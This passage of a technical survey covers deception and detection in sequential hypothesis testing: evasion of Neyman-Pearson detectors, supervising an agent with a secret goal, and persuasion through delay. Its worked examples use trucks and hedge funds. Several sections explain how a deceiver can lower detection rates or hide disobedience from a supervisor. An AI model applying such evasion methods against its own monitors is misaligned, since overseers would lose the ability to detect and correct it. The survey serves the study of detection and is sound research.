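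Pan and colleagues also consider an adversary who doesn't know which of two hypotheses is true and has to use the same table of probabilities for both. The observer then does at least as well as before, but they couldn't find an equilibrium because their upper and lower bounds on the payoff don't match. In the coin example, the adversary does just as well without knowing the hypothesis. If it changes about 23% of heads to tails and 18% of tails to heads, the same rule turns a 38% chance of heads into 40.5% and a 50% chance into 47.5%.

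### Messages from a rival

Another agent may offer the observer its conclusions instead of raw readings. If that agent is a competitor, the observer has to decide how much weight to give its conclusions. *Sequential Binary Hypothesis Testing with Competing Agents under Information Asymmetry*, by Raghavan, Niazi and Johansson, studies two agents who each want to be the first to identify the true state of the world with an error probability of at most $\beta$, such as rival firms trying to learn where the truck is going.

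After each private reading, an agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule and sends the other agent either its true belief $p$ or the inverted belief $1-p$. Each agent may then average the value it receives with its own belief, using any weights, before deciding whether to stop.

Raghavan and colleagues proved that the sender's best strategy is to toss a fair coin, then send its true belief on heads and the inverted belief on tails. Messages that were usually true would help its rival, and so would messages that were usually inverted, because the rival could invert them back.

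The receiver's best reply is to put all the weight on its own observations. But it can still infer how confident the sender is from the messages, since 0.97 and 0.03 express equal confidence in opposite conclusions. The receiver can therefore tell when the sender is about to stop, and in the model the receiver stops at the same moment and chooses whichever state it then finds more likely.

In their third result, the agent that reaches the required confidence first has an error probability of at most $\beta$. The other agent has to decide before reaching that confidence, and its error probability is only guaranteed to be at most 0.5.

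In the numerical study, the two agents had KL divergences of 0.14 and 0.496 per reading. The table shows the average number of readings over 100 trials.

| Required error probability | Weaker agent reaches it | Stronger agent reaches it | Both agents stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.70 | 7.95 | 6.95 |
| 1% | 30.52 | 10.85 | 10.34 |

The stronger agent nearly always finished first. Raghavan and colleagues conclude that communication has value even between competitors, because it shortens the whole process. However, the joint stopping time is when the faster agent finishes. The weaker agent saves about 13 readings at the 5% level by giving up early, usually before reaching its target confidence.

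The advice to ignore the content of the messages also depends on each agent knowing the distributions of its own readings but not its rival's. In the numerical study, the stronger agent's readings can take five values, and both states start out equally likely. If the first reading is the second of these values, the agent's belief is 0.167, so its message is either 0.167 or 0.833. No other first reading can produce either message. A rival who knew the distributions could therefore identify the reading and work out the true belief despite the coin toss. An observer who knows how a competitor's sensors work should check whether it can reconstruct the readings before it discards the messages.

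### Detectors that expect a strategic sender

An observer who knows more about the sender can use the sender's incentives to interpret a message. Economists model this as a signalling game. The sender has one of several types, such as normal user or intruder, and chooses a message. The receiver then updates its beliefs about the sender's type and acts. In a pooling equilibrium, all types send the same messages, so the receiver learns nothing and relies on its prior beliefs. In a separating equilibrium, each type sends different messages, so the receiver can identify the type. In a partly separating equilibrium, the messages make some types more likely but leave the receiver uncertain.

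*Hypothesis Testing Game for Cyber Deception* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) models a receiver who uses a hypothesis test, and has both pooling and partly separating equilibria. Whether the sender can deceive the receiver depends on the true type in a pooling equilibrium, and on the sender's costs in a partly separating one. Ordinary signalling games assume the receiver can't detect deception directly. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds a detector that sometimes gives a warning when the sender acts deceptively, and also has equilibria of both kinds.

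*Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion* (Hu, Chen and Zhu, 2022) works out how the receiver should change its decision rule. In the model, messages $m$ have distribution $f_0$ if they come from normal users and $f_1$ if they come from abnormal users. An attacker between the user and the receiver knows the user's type and can replace these distributions with $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$. The attacker wants to lower the detection rate, but it incurs a penalty for lying equal to $\ell$ times the KL divergence between the new distribution and the original.

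A passive detector is designed as if there were no attacker. It uses a Neyman–Pearson test, which flags messages with a high $f_1/f_0$ and gives the highest detection rate for a given limit on false alarms. The attacker's best response is to leave normal users' messages alone. For abnormal users, it multiplies the probability of every message the detector would flag by $e^{-1/\ell}$, then rescales the distribution to sum to 1.

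Hu and colleagues apply this to records of 11,743 intrusions and 13,450 normal network connections. About 97% of the intrusions involved a failed login, compared with 29% of the normal connections, so a detector that flags every failed login would catch about 97% of intrusions if nobody interfered. When the attacker follows the formula with a lying cost of $\ell=0.2$, the detector catches only about 16%, while its false-alarm rate stays at 29%.

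A proactive detector expects the messages to have the distributions $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$. It flags a message only if the probability that the user is normal, given that message, is below a limit $\alpha$. By Bayes' rule, this means

$$\frac{\sigma_1(m)}{\sigma_0(m)}>\frac{\Pr(H_0)}{\Pr(H_1)}\Big(\frac1\alpha-1\Big).$$

With the proportions in the network data and a limit of 5%, the detector flags a message only if an abnormal user is at least 22 times as likely as a normal user to send it. The detector now evaluates a message by how often the attacker would let each type of user send it, instead of treating its content as true.

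The attacker anticipates this rule too. In equilibrium, messages fall into three zones according to their original likelihood ratio $f_1/f_0$. The detector accepts messages with a low ratio and flags those with a high one. In the middle zone, the attacker blends $f_0$ and $f_1$ so that both types of user send the messages with the same relative frequencies. The detector is indifferent between accepting and flagging these messages, and it flags them at random. The highest ratio in this zone is $e^{1/\ell}$ times the lowest, or about 150 times for $\ell=0.2$, so the zone is wide when lying carries little penalty.

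For any positive, finite lying cost, Hu and colleagues found only hybrid equilibria, which partly reveal the user's type. If lying costs nothing and the detector's threshold is at least 1, the attacker can ensure that the detector never flags anything. If lying is prohibitively costly, the messages are honest and the detector's test reduces to an ordinary likelihood ratio test.

The proactive detector did better than the passive one in the network study, and better than a robust detector over most of the range of false-alarm rates. It still did worse than a detector that faced no attacker. It has an advantage over the robust detector because its design uses knowledge of the attacker's goal. A robust detector is designed to allow for every distortion within certain limits, including some that this attacker would never choose.

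None of these signalling games contains a sequential test, because the receiver decides after a single message and cannot wait for more evidence. Hu and colleagues extend their model to repeated messages, but the detector decides at every stage and has no rule for when to stop. In simulations of up to 20 stages, the attacker's messages came closer to the honest distributions over time, and the detector eventually identified the user. The passive detector was slow to catch abnormal users, and the proactive one was slow to stop raising false alarms.

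An observer could turn the proactive detector into a sequential test by adding up $\log(\sigma_1/\sigma_0)$ until the sum reaches one of Wald's thresholds. But an attacker who knew the test might stop early would probably distort the first few messages more heavily, so the existing model's $\sigma$'s would no longer be correct.

### Requiring behaviour that makes deviations stand out

Sometimes the observer has authority over the agent it is watching, as when a dispatcher tells a driver which route to take. *Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019) studies how a supervisor should choose its instructions when the agent may secretly pursue another goal. The supervisor sees where the agent goes but not which actions it takes.

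The instructions form a reference policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Let $\Gamma_S$ be the distribution of whole journeys if the agent obeys, and $\Gamma_A$ the distribution under the policy that it actually follows. The supervisor solves

$$\max_{\text{reference policy}}\ \min_{\text{agent's policy}}\ D(\Gamma_A\,\|\,\Gamma_S).$$

The reference policy must accomplish the supervisor's task and the agent's policy must achieve the secret goal, each with at least its own given probability. A high minimum lets the supervisor detect disobedience in fewer journeys.

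The paper's small example has four states and a single decision at the start. In the truck version, suppose the driver wants to visit a certain warehouse on at least 10% of journeys. Trucks on road B end up there 10% of the time anyway, perhaps because of diversions, but trucks on road A never do. Both roads are good enough for the dispatcher's purposes. If the dispatcher requires road B, the driver can obey perfectly and still visit the warehouse often enough, so the divergence is zero. If the dispatcher requires road A, an obedient driver never reaches the warehouse, so a single visit proves disobedience and the divergence is infinite.

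The divergence is infinite only if an obedient driver can never visit the warehouse. Suppose instead that an obedient driver on road A ends up there by accident once in a thousand journeys, and that the dispatcher learns only whether each journey included a visit. The divergence is then about 0.37, and the log-likelihood ratio takes about eight journeys on average to reach $\log 20$, a threshold it would never reach on road B.

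The supervisor's problem is hard to solve because it is not convex, so a policy that beats all similar policies may still not be the best overall. Karabag and colleagues show this with another example involving a single decision. The agent's goal forces it to take an action that leads to state 1 with probability 0.4 and state 2 with probability 0.6. The supervisor can require one of two other actions, or a mixture of them.

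| Required action | Chance of state 1 | Chance of state 2 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.32 | 0.08 | 1.30 |
| Second | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.22 |
| Even mixture | 0.235 | 0.115 | 1.20 |

The even mixture is worse than either action alone, so a search that starts from the second action and accepts only small improvements will stay there and never find the first. This is because KL divergence is a convex function of the reference distribution, so its maximum lies at an extreme point, and several extreme points may be local maxima. Karabag and colleagues also argue that no change of variables can make the problem convex, since the separate local maxima would remain.

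One algorithm divides the problem into a small one for each state and solves these repeatedly, but it isn't guaranteed to converge. A simpler approach is to use a linear program to choose the reference policy under which an obedient agent is least likely to achieve the secret goal by accident. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence between how often the deceptive and obedient agents achieve the goal is a lower bound on the divergence between their whole paths. Making the obedient agent less likely to achieve the goal raises this bound.

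The simpler approach can miss the best policy. In the table's example, an obedient agent reaches one of the two states 40% of the time with the first action and 30% with the second, so the linear program chooses the second. The first action is better because it makes state 2 very unusual, and the disobedient agent must go there 60% of the time. In a test on a 4×4 grid, though, both methods reached the same divergence of 0.150. At that rate, the log-likelihood ratio takes about 20 journeys to reach $\log 20$.

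Stricter instructions generally make disobedience easier to spot. On a 20×20 grid, where the agent wanted to reach a forbidden cell 30% of the time, a reference policy with an almost fixed route gave a divergence of 2.975, compared with 0.899 for a looser policy. One journey under the strict policy would therefore provide about as much evidence as three or four under the looser one. But strictness can conflict with the supervisor's other aims. For example, a dispatcher who wants drivers to avoid traffic jams has to leave them some choice of route, which a disobedient driver can use as cover.

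All of this requires the supervisor to know the agent's secret goal. A route that keeps drivers away from one warehouse may take them past another. If the supervisor suspects several goals, it can choose a policy that does reasonably well against each, but the most dangerous goal may be one it hasn't thought of.

### Which defence fits which channel

The table matches each kind of corruption with the defence that suits it and the information that the defence requires.

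| What the deceiver can corrupt | Suitable defence | What the observer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| A minority of independent sensors | Voting by $s-c$ sensors | The largest number of compromised sensors |
| Every reading, by a limited amount | A test of sets of distributions, or Wald's test of the closest pair | The limit on the distortion |
| Beliefs reported by a rival | Relying on its own readings and using messages only to tell when the rival will stop | Nothing about the rival's sensors |
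| Messages from a sender who finds lying costly | A likelihood ratio that allows for the sender's best distortion | The sender's aims and costs, and the honest distributions |
| The agent's own behaviour, if the observer can give instructions | Instructions that make the secret goal hard to reach by accident | The secret goal |

Voting doesn't help against a driver who deceives by driving differently, because it only confirms what the truck did. If the observer can't prescribe the route, its best option in the table is to treat the driving as a limited distortion. For instance, it can assume that an innocent truck gains at most 0.1 units per minute and a guilty one at least 0.4, and run Wald's test between those two values. The error guarantees hold for every steady gain outside that range, but a driver who gains 0.25 can still escape reliable detection.

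The observer may not know which channel the deceiver is using, but comparing the sensors can help. Cameras that disagree by more than their usual scatter point to a fault or tampering. If all seven cameras show the same odd detour, the truck almost certainly took it, and the observer should try to explain the detour rather than decide which camera to distrust.

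## Checking what is assumed about the observer's model and costs

A deceiver who is wrong about the observer may waste effort on misdirection that fools nobody. The observer may also trust a test that no longer works if it has the wrong model of the deceiver. Zhou and colleagues make strong assumptions about both. Some are easy to relax, but relaxing others changes what the deceiver should do.

### The observer that the deceiver imagines

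The deceiver plans against an envisioned observer because it needs a definite statistic to influence. In the model of Zhou and colleagues, the deceiver never learns the verdict, so it cannot correct its idea of this observer. Even if nobody were running the test, the deceiver at the highest intensity in their first experiment would incur a cost of 1.32 for the journey, compared with 0.33 for driving it honestly. A real deceiver could look for reactions, such as a patrol car that appears after some journeys but not others.

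The deceiver can allow for uncertainty about the observer quite easily. Suppose there are several possible observers, each testing for a different push $p_t$. In the expected log-likelihood ratio, the deceiver's own push is multiplied only by the average of these $p_t$, so the deceiver treats that average as the pattern to follow. The problem stays linear-quadratic and still has a solution whenever $\kappa\le1$. With a constant pattern, a deceiver who thinks there is a 50% chance that nobody is watching should push half as hard as one who is sure of being watched. If two equally likely observers are testing for equal pushes in opposite directions, the average is zero and the deceiver should drive honestly.

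The deceiver's statistic also includes the velocity. This simplifies the calculation, but the actual observer cannot see the velocity. The conference paper describes it as "available to the red team in the blue team's vision", but also assumes that this imagined red team sees only positions. Zhou and colleagues dropped the phrase from the later version, which says only that the deceiver has access to the velocity.

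How much this matters depends on the length of the journey. Under a constant push, with the noise levels and task costs of the first experiment, an observer who sees only positions but knows the starting velocity and the acceleration rule collects about 86% of the evidence over one time unit. On a very long journey, the share falls to half. To correct for this, the deceiver can track the observer's velocity estimate under each of the two hypotheses. The problem then has four state variables instead of two and is still linear-quadratic, but the old limit on $\lambda$ no longer guarantees a solution. The deceiver must also know which acceleration rule the observer assumes.

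The envisioned observer knows the equations of motion but not the task, yet its $H_0$ comes from the task. Without knowing the task, it would have no reason to expect a push of zero. It could learn what is ordinary from past journeys, provided those journeys were honest.

The observer can check the noise level more easily, since 200 closely spaced positions are enough to estimate $\sigma_W^2$ to within about 10%. This check matters because an observer who assumes half the true variance doubles every value of the log-likelihood ratio, so a test designed for 5% error rates has error rates of about 19%.

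### A single pattern and linear rules

Zhou and colleagues restrict the deceiver to linear rules because the task has linear dynamics and quadratic costs. No nonlinear rule does better under these conditions.

The single pattern is a stronger assumption, because it requires the observer to be testing for exactly the pattern that the deceiver has chosen. In the first experiment, the pattern is a sine wave that repeats every 0.2 time units. Suppose that the observer tests for the same wave shifted by an angle $\varphi$. If the position changes little within a cycle, the average evidence for $H_1$ is proportional to

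$$\kappa\cos\varphi-\tfrac12.$$

Even at full intensity, this is zero when $\varphi$ is 60 degrees. A deceiver who performed the whole pattern 0.033 time units early or late would provide no net evidence for it.

An observer can guard against unknown timing by averaging over several shifted patterns, as with any other family of alternatives. The deceiver can also average over shifts, and if it thinks all shifts of up to 60 degrees in either direction are equally likely, the average pattern is the same wave at 83% of its original height.

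### An average instead of a verdict

The conference paper gives early stopping as a reason for using a sequential test but makes little use of the test's sequential features. The deceiver's objective contains only the average log-likelihood ratio at a fixed time $T$, with no thresholds or stopping rule.

For a constant push, it is possible to work out what a deceiver should do if it cares about the verdict instead. Suppose that $H_1$ predicts a push $u$, and that the observer stops when the sum $S$ reaches $\pm\log 19$. The deceiver gains $R$ if the observer accepts $H_1$, and pays $r_\beta\beta^2/2$ per unit of time until the observer decides. Write $K=r_\beta\sigma_W^2$, which is also the largest permitted value of $\lambda$, and let $W(S)$ be the deceiver's best expected gain, net of control costs, from the current sum onwards. Then

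$$\max_\beta\left\{-\frac{r_\beta}{2}\beta^2+\frac{u(\beta-u/2)}{\sigma_W^2}W'+\frac{u^2}{2\sigma_W^2}W''\right\}=0.$$

The best push is $\beta=uW'(S)/K$. Substituting it back gives $W''-W'+(W')^2/K=0$. Setting $W=K\log\phi$ turns this into $\phi''=\phi'$, so $\phi=A+Be^S$. The payoffs at the thresholds, 0 at the lower and $R$ at the upper, determine $A$ and $B$.

If $R=K\log 19$, then $A=B$ and

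$$\beta=u\,\frac{e^S}{1+e^S}.$$

The fraction on the right is the probability that an observer who started with even odds now assigns to $H_1$. So the deceiver performs half the pattern at first, then nearly all of it if the sum approaches the upper threshold, or almost none if it approaches the lower one. With this strategy, the observer accepts $H_1$ half the time and the average control cost is $0.83K$. Always performing half the pattern would achieve the same result at an average control cost of $1.08K$.

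In this solution, $W'(S)$ replaces $\lambda$, so the value of another unit of evidence depends on how close the observer is to a decision. The rule is no longer linear in position and velocity, because it depends on the whole record through $S$. For a general $R$, the push multiplies the odds of a verdict for $H_1$ by $e^{R/K}$.

### Trusting the leak

The actual observer's whole strategy depends on agents whom the deceiver never notices. A deceiver who discovered them could use them to pass on a false plan.

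The observer can check whether the deceiver has adopted an altered pattern. In the main counter-deception experiment, the quadratic penalty with weight 1 led the observer to cut the pattern from 1 to about 0.32. If the deceiver followed the new pattern, one journey would give about 10 units of log-likelihood on average in favour of the new pattern over the old, well above a threshold of 2.94.

This assumes that the observer knows the starting velocity. If it doesn't, most of the evidence disappears, because the journey is so short that the two patterns differ mainly by a nearly constant push, which would look almost the same as a different starting velocity.

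### Observers that learn between journeys

The deceiver also assumes that the observer won't revise its test from one journey to the next. Suppose a truck gains 0.2 units per minute on every secret run, and the observer is testing for a gain of 0.5. As calculated earlier, the truck passes as ordinary 64% of the time. If the observer later finds out which runs were secret, it can test for 0.2 instead. With 5% error rates, it then catches 95% of secret runs, after about 132 minutes on average.

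Cao and colleagues used an observer with this ability to learn, a neural network that reads a sequence of positions and assigns a probability to each of five possible destinations. They first trained it on shortest paths. On every later trip, it made its prediction after seeing between 40% and 60% of the route, then took one training step when the trip ended. The planner received the observer's probabilities after each trip.

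They compared their planner with an honest one, two designed to keep the destination ambiguous to a fixed observer, and one that only updated its strategy after every trip. Their own planner also updated its strategy after every trip, and it revised its starting strategy every two trips. Each run lasted 400 trips, and they repeated the experiment 100 times on grids of 49×49 and 100×100 cells.

Cao and colleagues' planner remained the most deceptive throughout. They also tested the planners against pirates that chased the agent by heading for the destination the observer rated most likely. They ran 100 trials for each planner, with observers that had learned from 50, 200 and 400 trips. The pirates caught every type of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but the increase was slowest for the new planner.

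Revising the starting strategy after every trip worked about as well as the simple updating method, and very long intervals between revisions made the planner slow to adapt.

Cao and colleagues argue that their planner does better because it anticipates how the observer will learn. Their proof relies on a term that measures how the current route will change the observer's next update, but their formula for the planner's own update omits this term. In the experiments, they simplified the formula further by dropping second-order derivatives. The results show that the method works on these grids, but they are weak evidence that it works because it anticipates the observer's learning. The planner may do better simply because it varies its routes more.

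The planner also gets unusually good feedback, because it sees the observer's probabilities after each trip. A gang watching a cash truck would not share these with the driver, who might learn only whether the gang attacked. That is much weaker evidence of what the gang believed. The observer has an unrealistic handicap too, because it takes only one training step per trip. A gang that kept its old records could study them again and might learn faster.

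### What it costs to watch

So far, the observer has calculated its thresholds from chosen error rates, but it can instead start from the costs of mistakes and of watching. *Parameter Estimation* (2013) assigns a cost to each type of error and to each unit of time, and proves that the best rule is to stop when the observer's belief first leaves a certain interval. *Bayesian sequential testing of the drift of a Brownian motion* (2015) recounts that when a continuous path has only two possible drifts, the problem has an explicit solution in terms of the observer's current probability for one of them.

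Take the running example in continuous time, with a drift of 0 under $H_0$ and 0.5 under $H_1$, and a variance of 1 per minute. The two hypotheses start out equally likely. An error costs $L=100$ and each minute of watching costs $c$. By symmetry, the best thresholds are $\pm b$ for some $b$. The chance of an error is $1/(1+e^b)$, and the average duration is the average final evidence divided by the KL divergence per minute, $D=0.125$. The expected cost is therefore

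$$\frac{L}{1+e^b}+\frac{c}{D}\,b\tanh\frac b2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives

$$\sinh b+b=\frac{LD}{2c}.$$

| Cost per minute | Best thresholds | Chance of error | Average minutes of watching | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±2.95 | 5% | 21 | 15.6 |
| 1 | ±2.13 | 11% | 13 | 24.0 |
| 2 | ±1.34 | 21% | 6.3 | 33.3 |
| 5 | ±0.61 | 35% | 1.4 | 42.4 |

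The familiar 5% error rates are therefore right for an observer whose cost is about 0.5 per minute. At a cost of 5 per minute, the observer should stop after a minute or two and accept an error rate above one third. Guessing immediately would have a cost of 50.

A deceiver can exploit this by making the truck harder to follow, for example by using remote roads or driving at night. If this raises the cost of watching from 1 to 5 per minute, an ordinary truck has a 35% chance of causing a false alarm instead of 11%, and a truck that behaves exactly as $H_1$ predicts has a 35% chance of passing as ordinary. The truck's positions still provide as much evidence per minute as before. If the cost were still 1 per minute, a decoy driver would have to perform about 36% of the pattern to have a 35% chance of causing a false alarm.

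The thresholds depend only on $LD/c$. If the observer recalculates them, making watching five times as costly has the same effect on them as cutting $D$ to a fifth, which would require the deviation to shrink from 0.5 to 0.22 units per minute. If the observer keeps its thresholds fixed, the higher cost of watching raises its total cost but leaves its error rate at 11%.

An observer who has to buy one-minute readings should guess immediately if each one costs more than 9.9. The first reading is worth that much because it reduces the chance of error from 50% to about 40%, and further readings are worth less on average.

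### Delaying the recognition of a change

Sometimes the deceiver only needs to delay the observer in reaching the right conclusion. Budkuley and Choudhari (2026), in *Interactive Bayesian Deception under Strategic Timing*, use the example of a hedge fund that holds a failing asset and wants to sell it before a rating agency notices. The fund controls the data the agency sees. The agency can pay for audits, which are probes that may produce clearer data.

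In their model, a change occurs at a random time $\Lambda$. If it has not happened yet, it happens in the next period with probability $p$. The fund commits in advance to two signal distributions for each possible probe, one for before the change and one for after it. The agency knows these distributions. Its cost is $c_1$ for an alarm before the change and $c_2$ for every period of delay after it, plus the cost of its probes.

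The agency keeps track of $\rho_t$, the probability that the change has already happened. Each period, it first allows for a new change, then updates on the signal $s$:

$$\bar\rho=\rho_{t-1}+(1-\rho_{t-1})p,\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\bar\rho\,Q(s)}{\bar\rho\,Q(s)+(1-\bar\rho)P(s)},$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions before and after the change for the chosen probe. Budkuley and Choudhari's first theorem says that the agency should raise the alarm when $\rho_t$ reaches a threshold. It needs no lower threshold, because it can never rule out a change in the future.

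The model lets the threshold vary with the agency's full beliefs about when the change happened, but the threshold is constant. The chance of a new change is the same in every period, and the signals depend only on whether the change has happened, so $\rho_t$ contains everything relevant to future costs. It would not if the fund could make its signals depend on how long ago the change occurred.

Suppose that $p=1\%$, $c_1=100$ and $c_2=1$, and that the fund provides no information. The agency then raises the alarm once $\rho_t$ reaches 50%, after 69 periods. In half of all cases the change has not happened by then, and the average delay, counting those cases as zero, is 19 periods.

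The fund can do much better by promising to report the change exactly 68 periods late. Before each report, waiting for it has a lower expected cost than an immediate alarm, so the agency waits, and every alarm comes 68 periods after the change. Budkuley and Choudhari's model excludes this strategy because in it the fund's signals can't depend on how long ago the change occurred.

Their second theorem, on how much the fund can gain, adapts a result from Bayesian persuasion, the study of how a sender who commits to an information policy can influence a rational receiver. The sender's signals can produce any distribution of later beliefs that averages to the receiver's prior. The sender's best expected payoff is therefore the concave closure of its payoff function, evaluated at the prior. The concave closure is the lowest concave function that lies on or above the payoff function.

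In their example, the change happens at time 0, 1 or 2, and the fund wants an alarm at time 1 if the change happens then. The agency raises the alarm at time 1 if it puts the probability of a change at that time at 30% or more, but its prior is 20%. The fund's signal raises this probability to 30% two thirds of the time and lowers it to zero otherwise. This raises the fund's expected payoff from zero to 0.2.

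The signal in the example breaks the model's rules because it has different distributions for changes at times 0 and 1, although both changes have happened by time 1. The stated probabilities imply priors of 70%, 20% and 10% for changes at times 0, 1 and 2. With permitted signals, the fund could at best rule out a change at time 2 when it is at time 1, which would raise the probability of a change at time 1 to only 22%. The fund would gain nothing from this, so the concave closure is an upper limit that the fund may not be able to reach.

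The theorem also treats the agency's stopping rule as fixed, but the agency's willingness to wait depends on the information it expects later. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024) deals with this by choosing the joint distribution of stopping beliefs and stopping times, and requiring that the receiver always prefers to wait when the plan calls for waiting. The late report in the example above meets this requirement.

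A sender can also influence a receiver by timing alone. In *Best Garbling is No Garbling* (2025), the sender can distort a flow of information and decide when it ends, but faces a rising cost for delay. Its main theorem is that the sender never needs to distort the information, because choosing when to stop is enough. For instance, if a receiver starts with a probability of 20% and acts at 30%, the sender can supply undistorted evidence and stop if the probability reaches 30%. A correct probability does not rise or fall on average, so it reaches 30% at most two thirds of the time. *Strategic Persuasion Through Information Timeliness* (2026) studies a sender who controls how often the receiver gets updates about sources that switch between two states.

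All these receivers know the sender's policy and interpret what they see correctly. The sender can delay their decisions or make them act on less information, but it can't make their beliefs wrong on average. The deceiver in Zhou and colleagues' model has more room to mislead because the envisioned observer doesn't account for the deceiver's strategy.

### Why behaviour does not reveal costs

A deceiver who wants to exploit the observer's cost of watching needs to know that cost, and might try to infer it from the observer's past decisions. Inferring an agent's aims or costs from its behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Its basic difficulty is that different costs can lead to the same behaviour.

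In the running example, an observer with $L=100$ and $c=1$ uses the same thresholds as one with $L=500$ and $c=5$, so no record of their decisions could distinguish them. But if a deceiver adds 4 to the cost of each minute, the first observer's error rate rises from 11% to 35%, while the second's rises only to 19%. So a deceiver could know exactly how the observer behaves and still misjudge the effect of raising the cost of watching.

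Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out what an analyst can learn about a sequential tester. The analyst observes the tester in several environments where the costs of errors vary but the sensors and the cost of a reading stay the same. The analyst knows the truth in each trial, the tester's final decision and the average number of readings, but not how accurate the sensors are. Since only ratios of costs matter, the analyst sets the cost of a reading to 1.

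The method compares the tester's strategies with one another. For equal losses from both types of error, let $e_m$ be the error rate in environment $m$, and $N_m$ the average number of readings. If the tester chose well, its strategy in environment $m$ can't cost more there than its strategy from any other environment $n$:

$$L_me_m+N_m\le L_me_n+N_n.$$

The inequalities give fairly loose bounds for the observers in the table above whose costs are 1 and 5 per minute. Measured in minutes of watching, their true losses from an error are 100 and 20, but the inequalities show only that the first is at least 48.5 and the second at most 48.5. Adding the observer whose cost is 2 per minute, and whose true loss is 50, narrows the ranges to at least 70 for the first observer, at most 33 for the second, and between 33 and 70 for the added one.

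Every set of costs within the ranges fits the data equally well, even with unlimited trials. Observing more environments narrows the ranges, but with only one environment, there are no other strategies to compare with the tester's. An analyst who knew $D$ and was sure that the tester used the best possible thresholds could solve for $L/c$ exactly, but Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy's method assumes neither. Passing their test shows only that the tester could not have done better by switching to a strategy it used in another environment.

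They also computed single estimates for 100 simulated environments with several hypotheses, using ten million trials in each. Among the costs that fit, their method favours those that satisfy the inequalities by a wide margin, but it penalises large costs. With the best penalty setting, the estimates were off by 4.2% overall. Guessing 7 every time would have been off by about 24%, since the true costs were spread evenly between 4 and 10. However, they found the best setting by comparing the estimates with the true costs, which a real analyst couldn't do.

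*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains why the analyst doesn't need to see the individual readings. The analyst can treat a sequential test as a single choice of how much information to acquire, followed by a decision, and so can apply methods for one-step choices.

Similarly, Zhou and colleagues note that an observer can't determine the deceiver's costs from the deceiver's strategy without knowing the form of those costs. Even if it knows the form, it can't learn $r_\beta$, the weight on the push, from an honest journey, because an honest driver never uses the push. It can't learn the weight at full intensity either, because the push then equals $f_cY_t+f_d$ whatever $r_\beta$ is.

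### When one side's loss is not the other's gain

Pan and colleagues chose a zero-sum game because it represents the worst case for the observer. An observer who prepares for the worst case doesn't need to know the adversary's costs. This works in their game because the adversary can distort the data only within a known limit. If a driver can push without limit, only the cost of pushing restrains it.

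The adaptive deceiver makes this clear. If an ordinary truck triggers a false alarm with probability $\alpha$, a deceiver with reward $R$ obtains a verdict for $H_1$ with probability

$$\frac{\alpha e^{R/K}}{1-\alpha+\alpha e^{R/K}}.$$

If pushing costs almost nothing, $K$ is close to zero and the deceiver's chance of success approaches 1, however strict the test. An observer who knows that $R/K=\log 19$ can reduce the deceiver's chance of success from 50% to 5% by setting $\alpha$ to 0.28% instead of 5%. This roughly doubles the upper threshold, so the observer has to watch for longer before accepting $H_1$.

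In a game that isn't zero-sum, an outcome can be bad for both sides, as when the driver wastes fuel on deception and the observer wastes time watching. Committing to a strategy first can also be an advantage, whereas it makes no difference in a zero-sum game where both sides can randomise. For example, an observer might announce a strict test, hoping to make deception less worthwhile for the driver.

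Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019) proved in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games* that their fixed-size games have equilibria in which the players may randomise. As the amount of data grows, the error probabilities shrink at exponential rates that depend on both the adversary's parameters and the honest distributions. An observer therefore needs to know something about the adversary's aims and costs to predict how reliable its test will be.

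Misjudging those costs can make deception much more likely to succeed. If the observer sets $\alpha$ to 0.28% because it believes that $R/K=\log 19$, but the true value is twice that, the deceiver succeeds 50% of the time instead of 5%.
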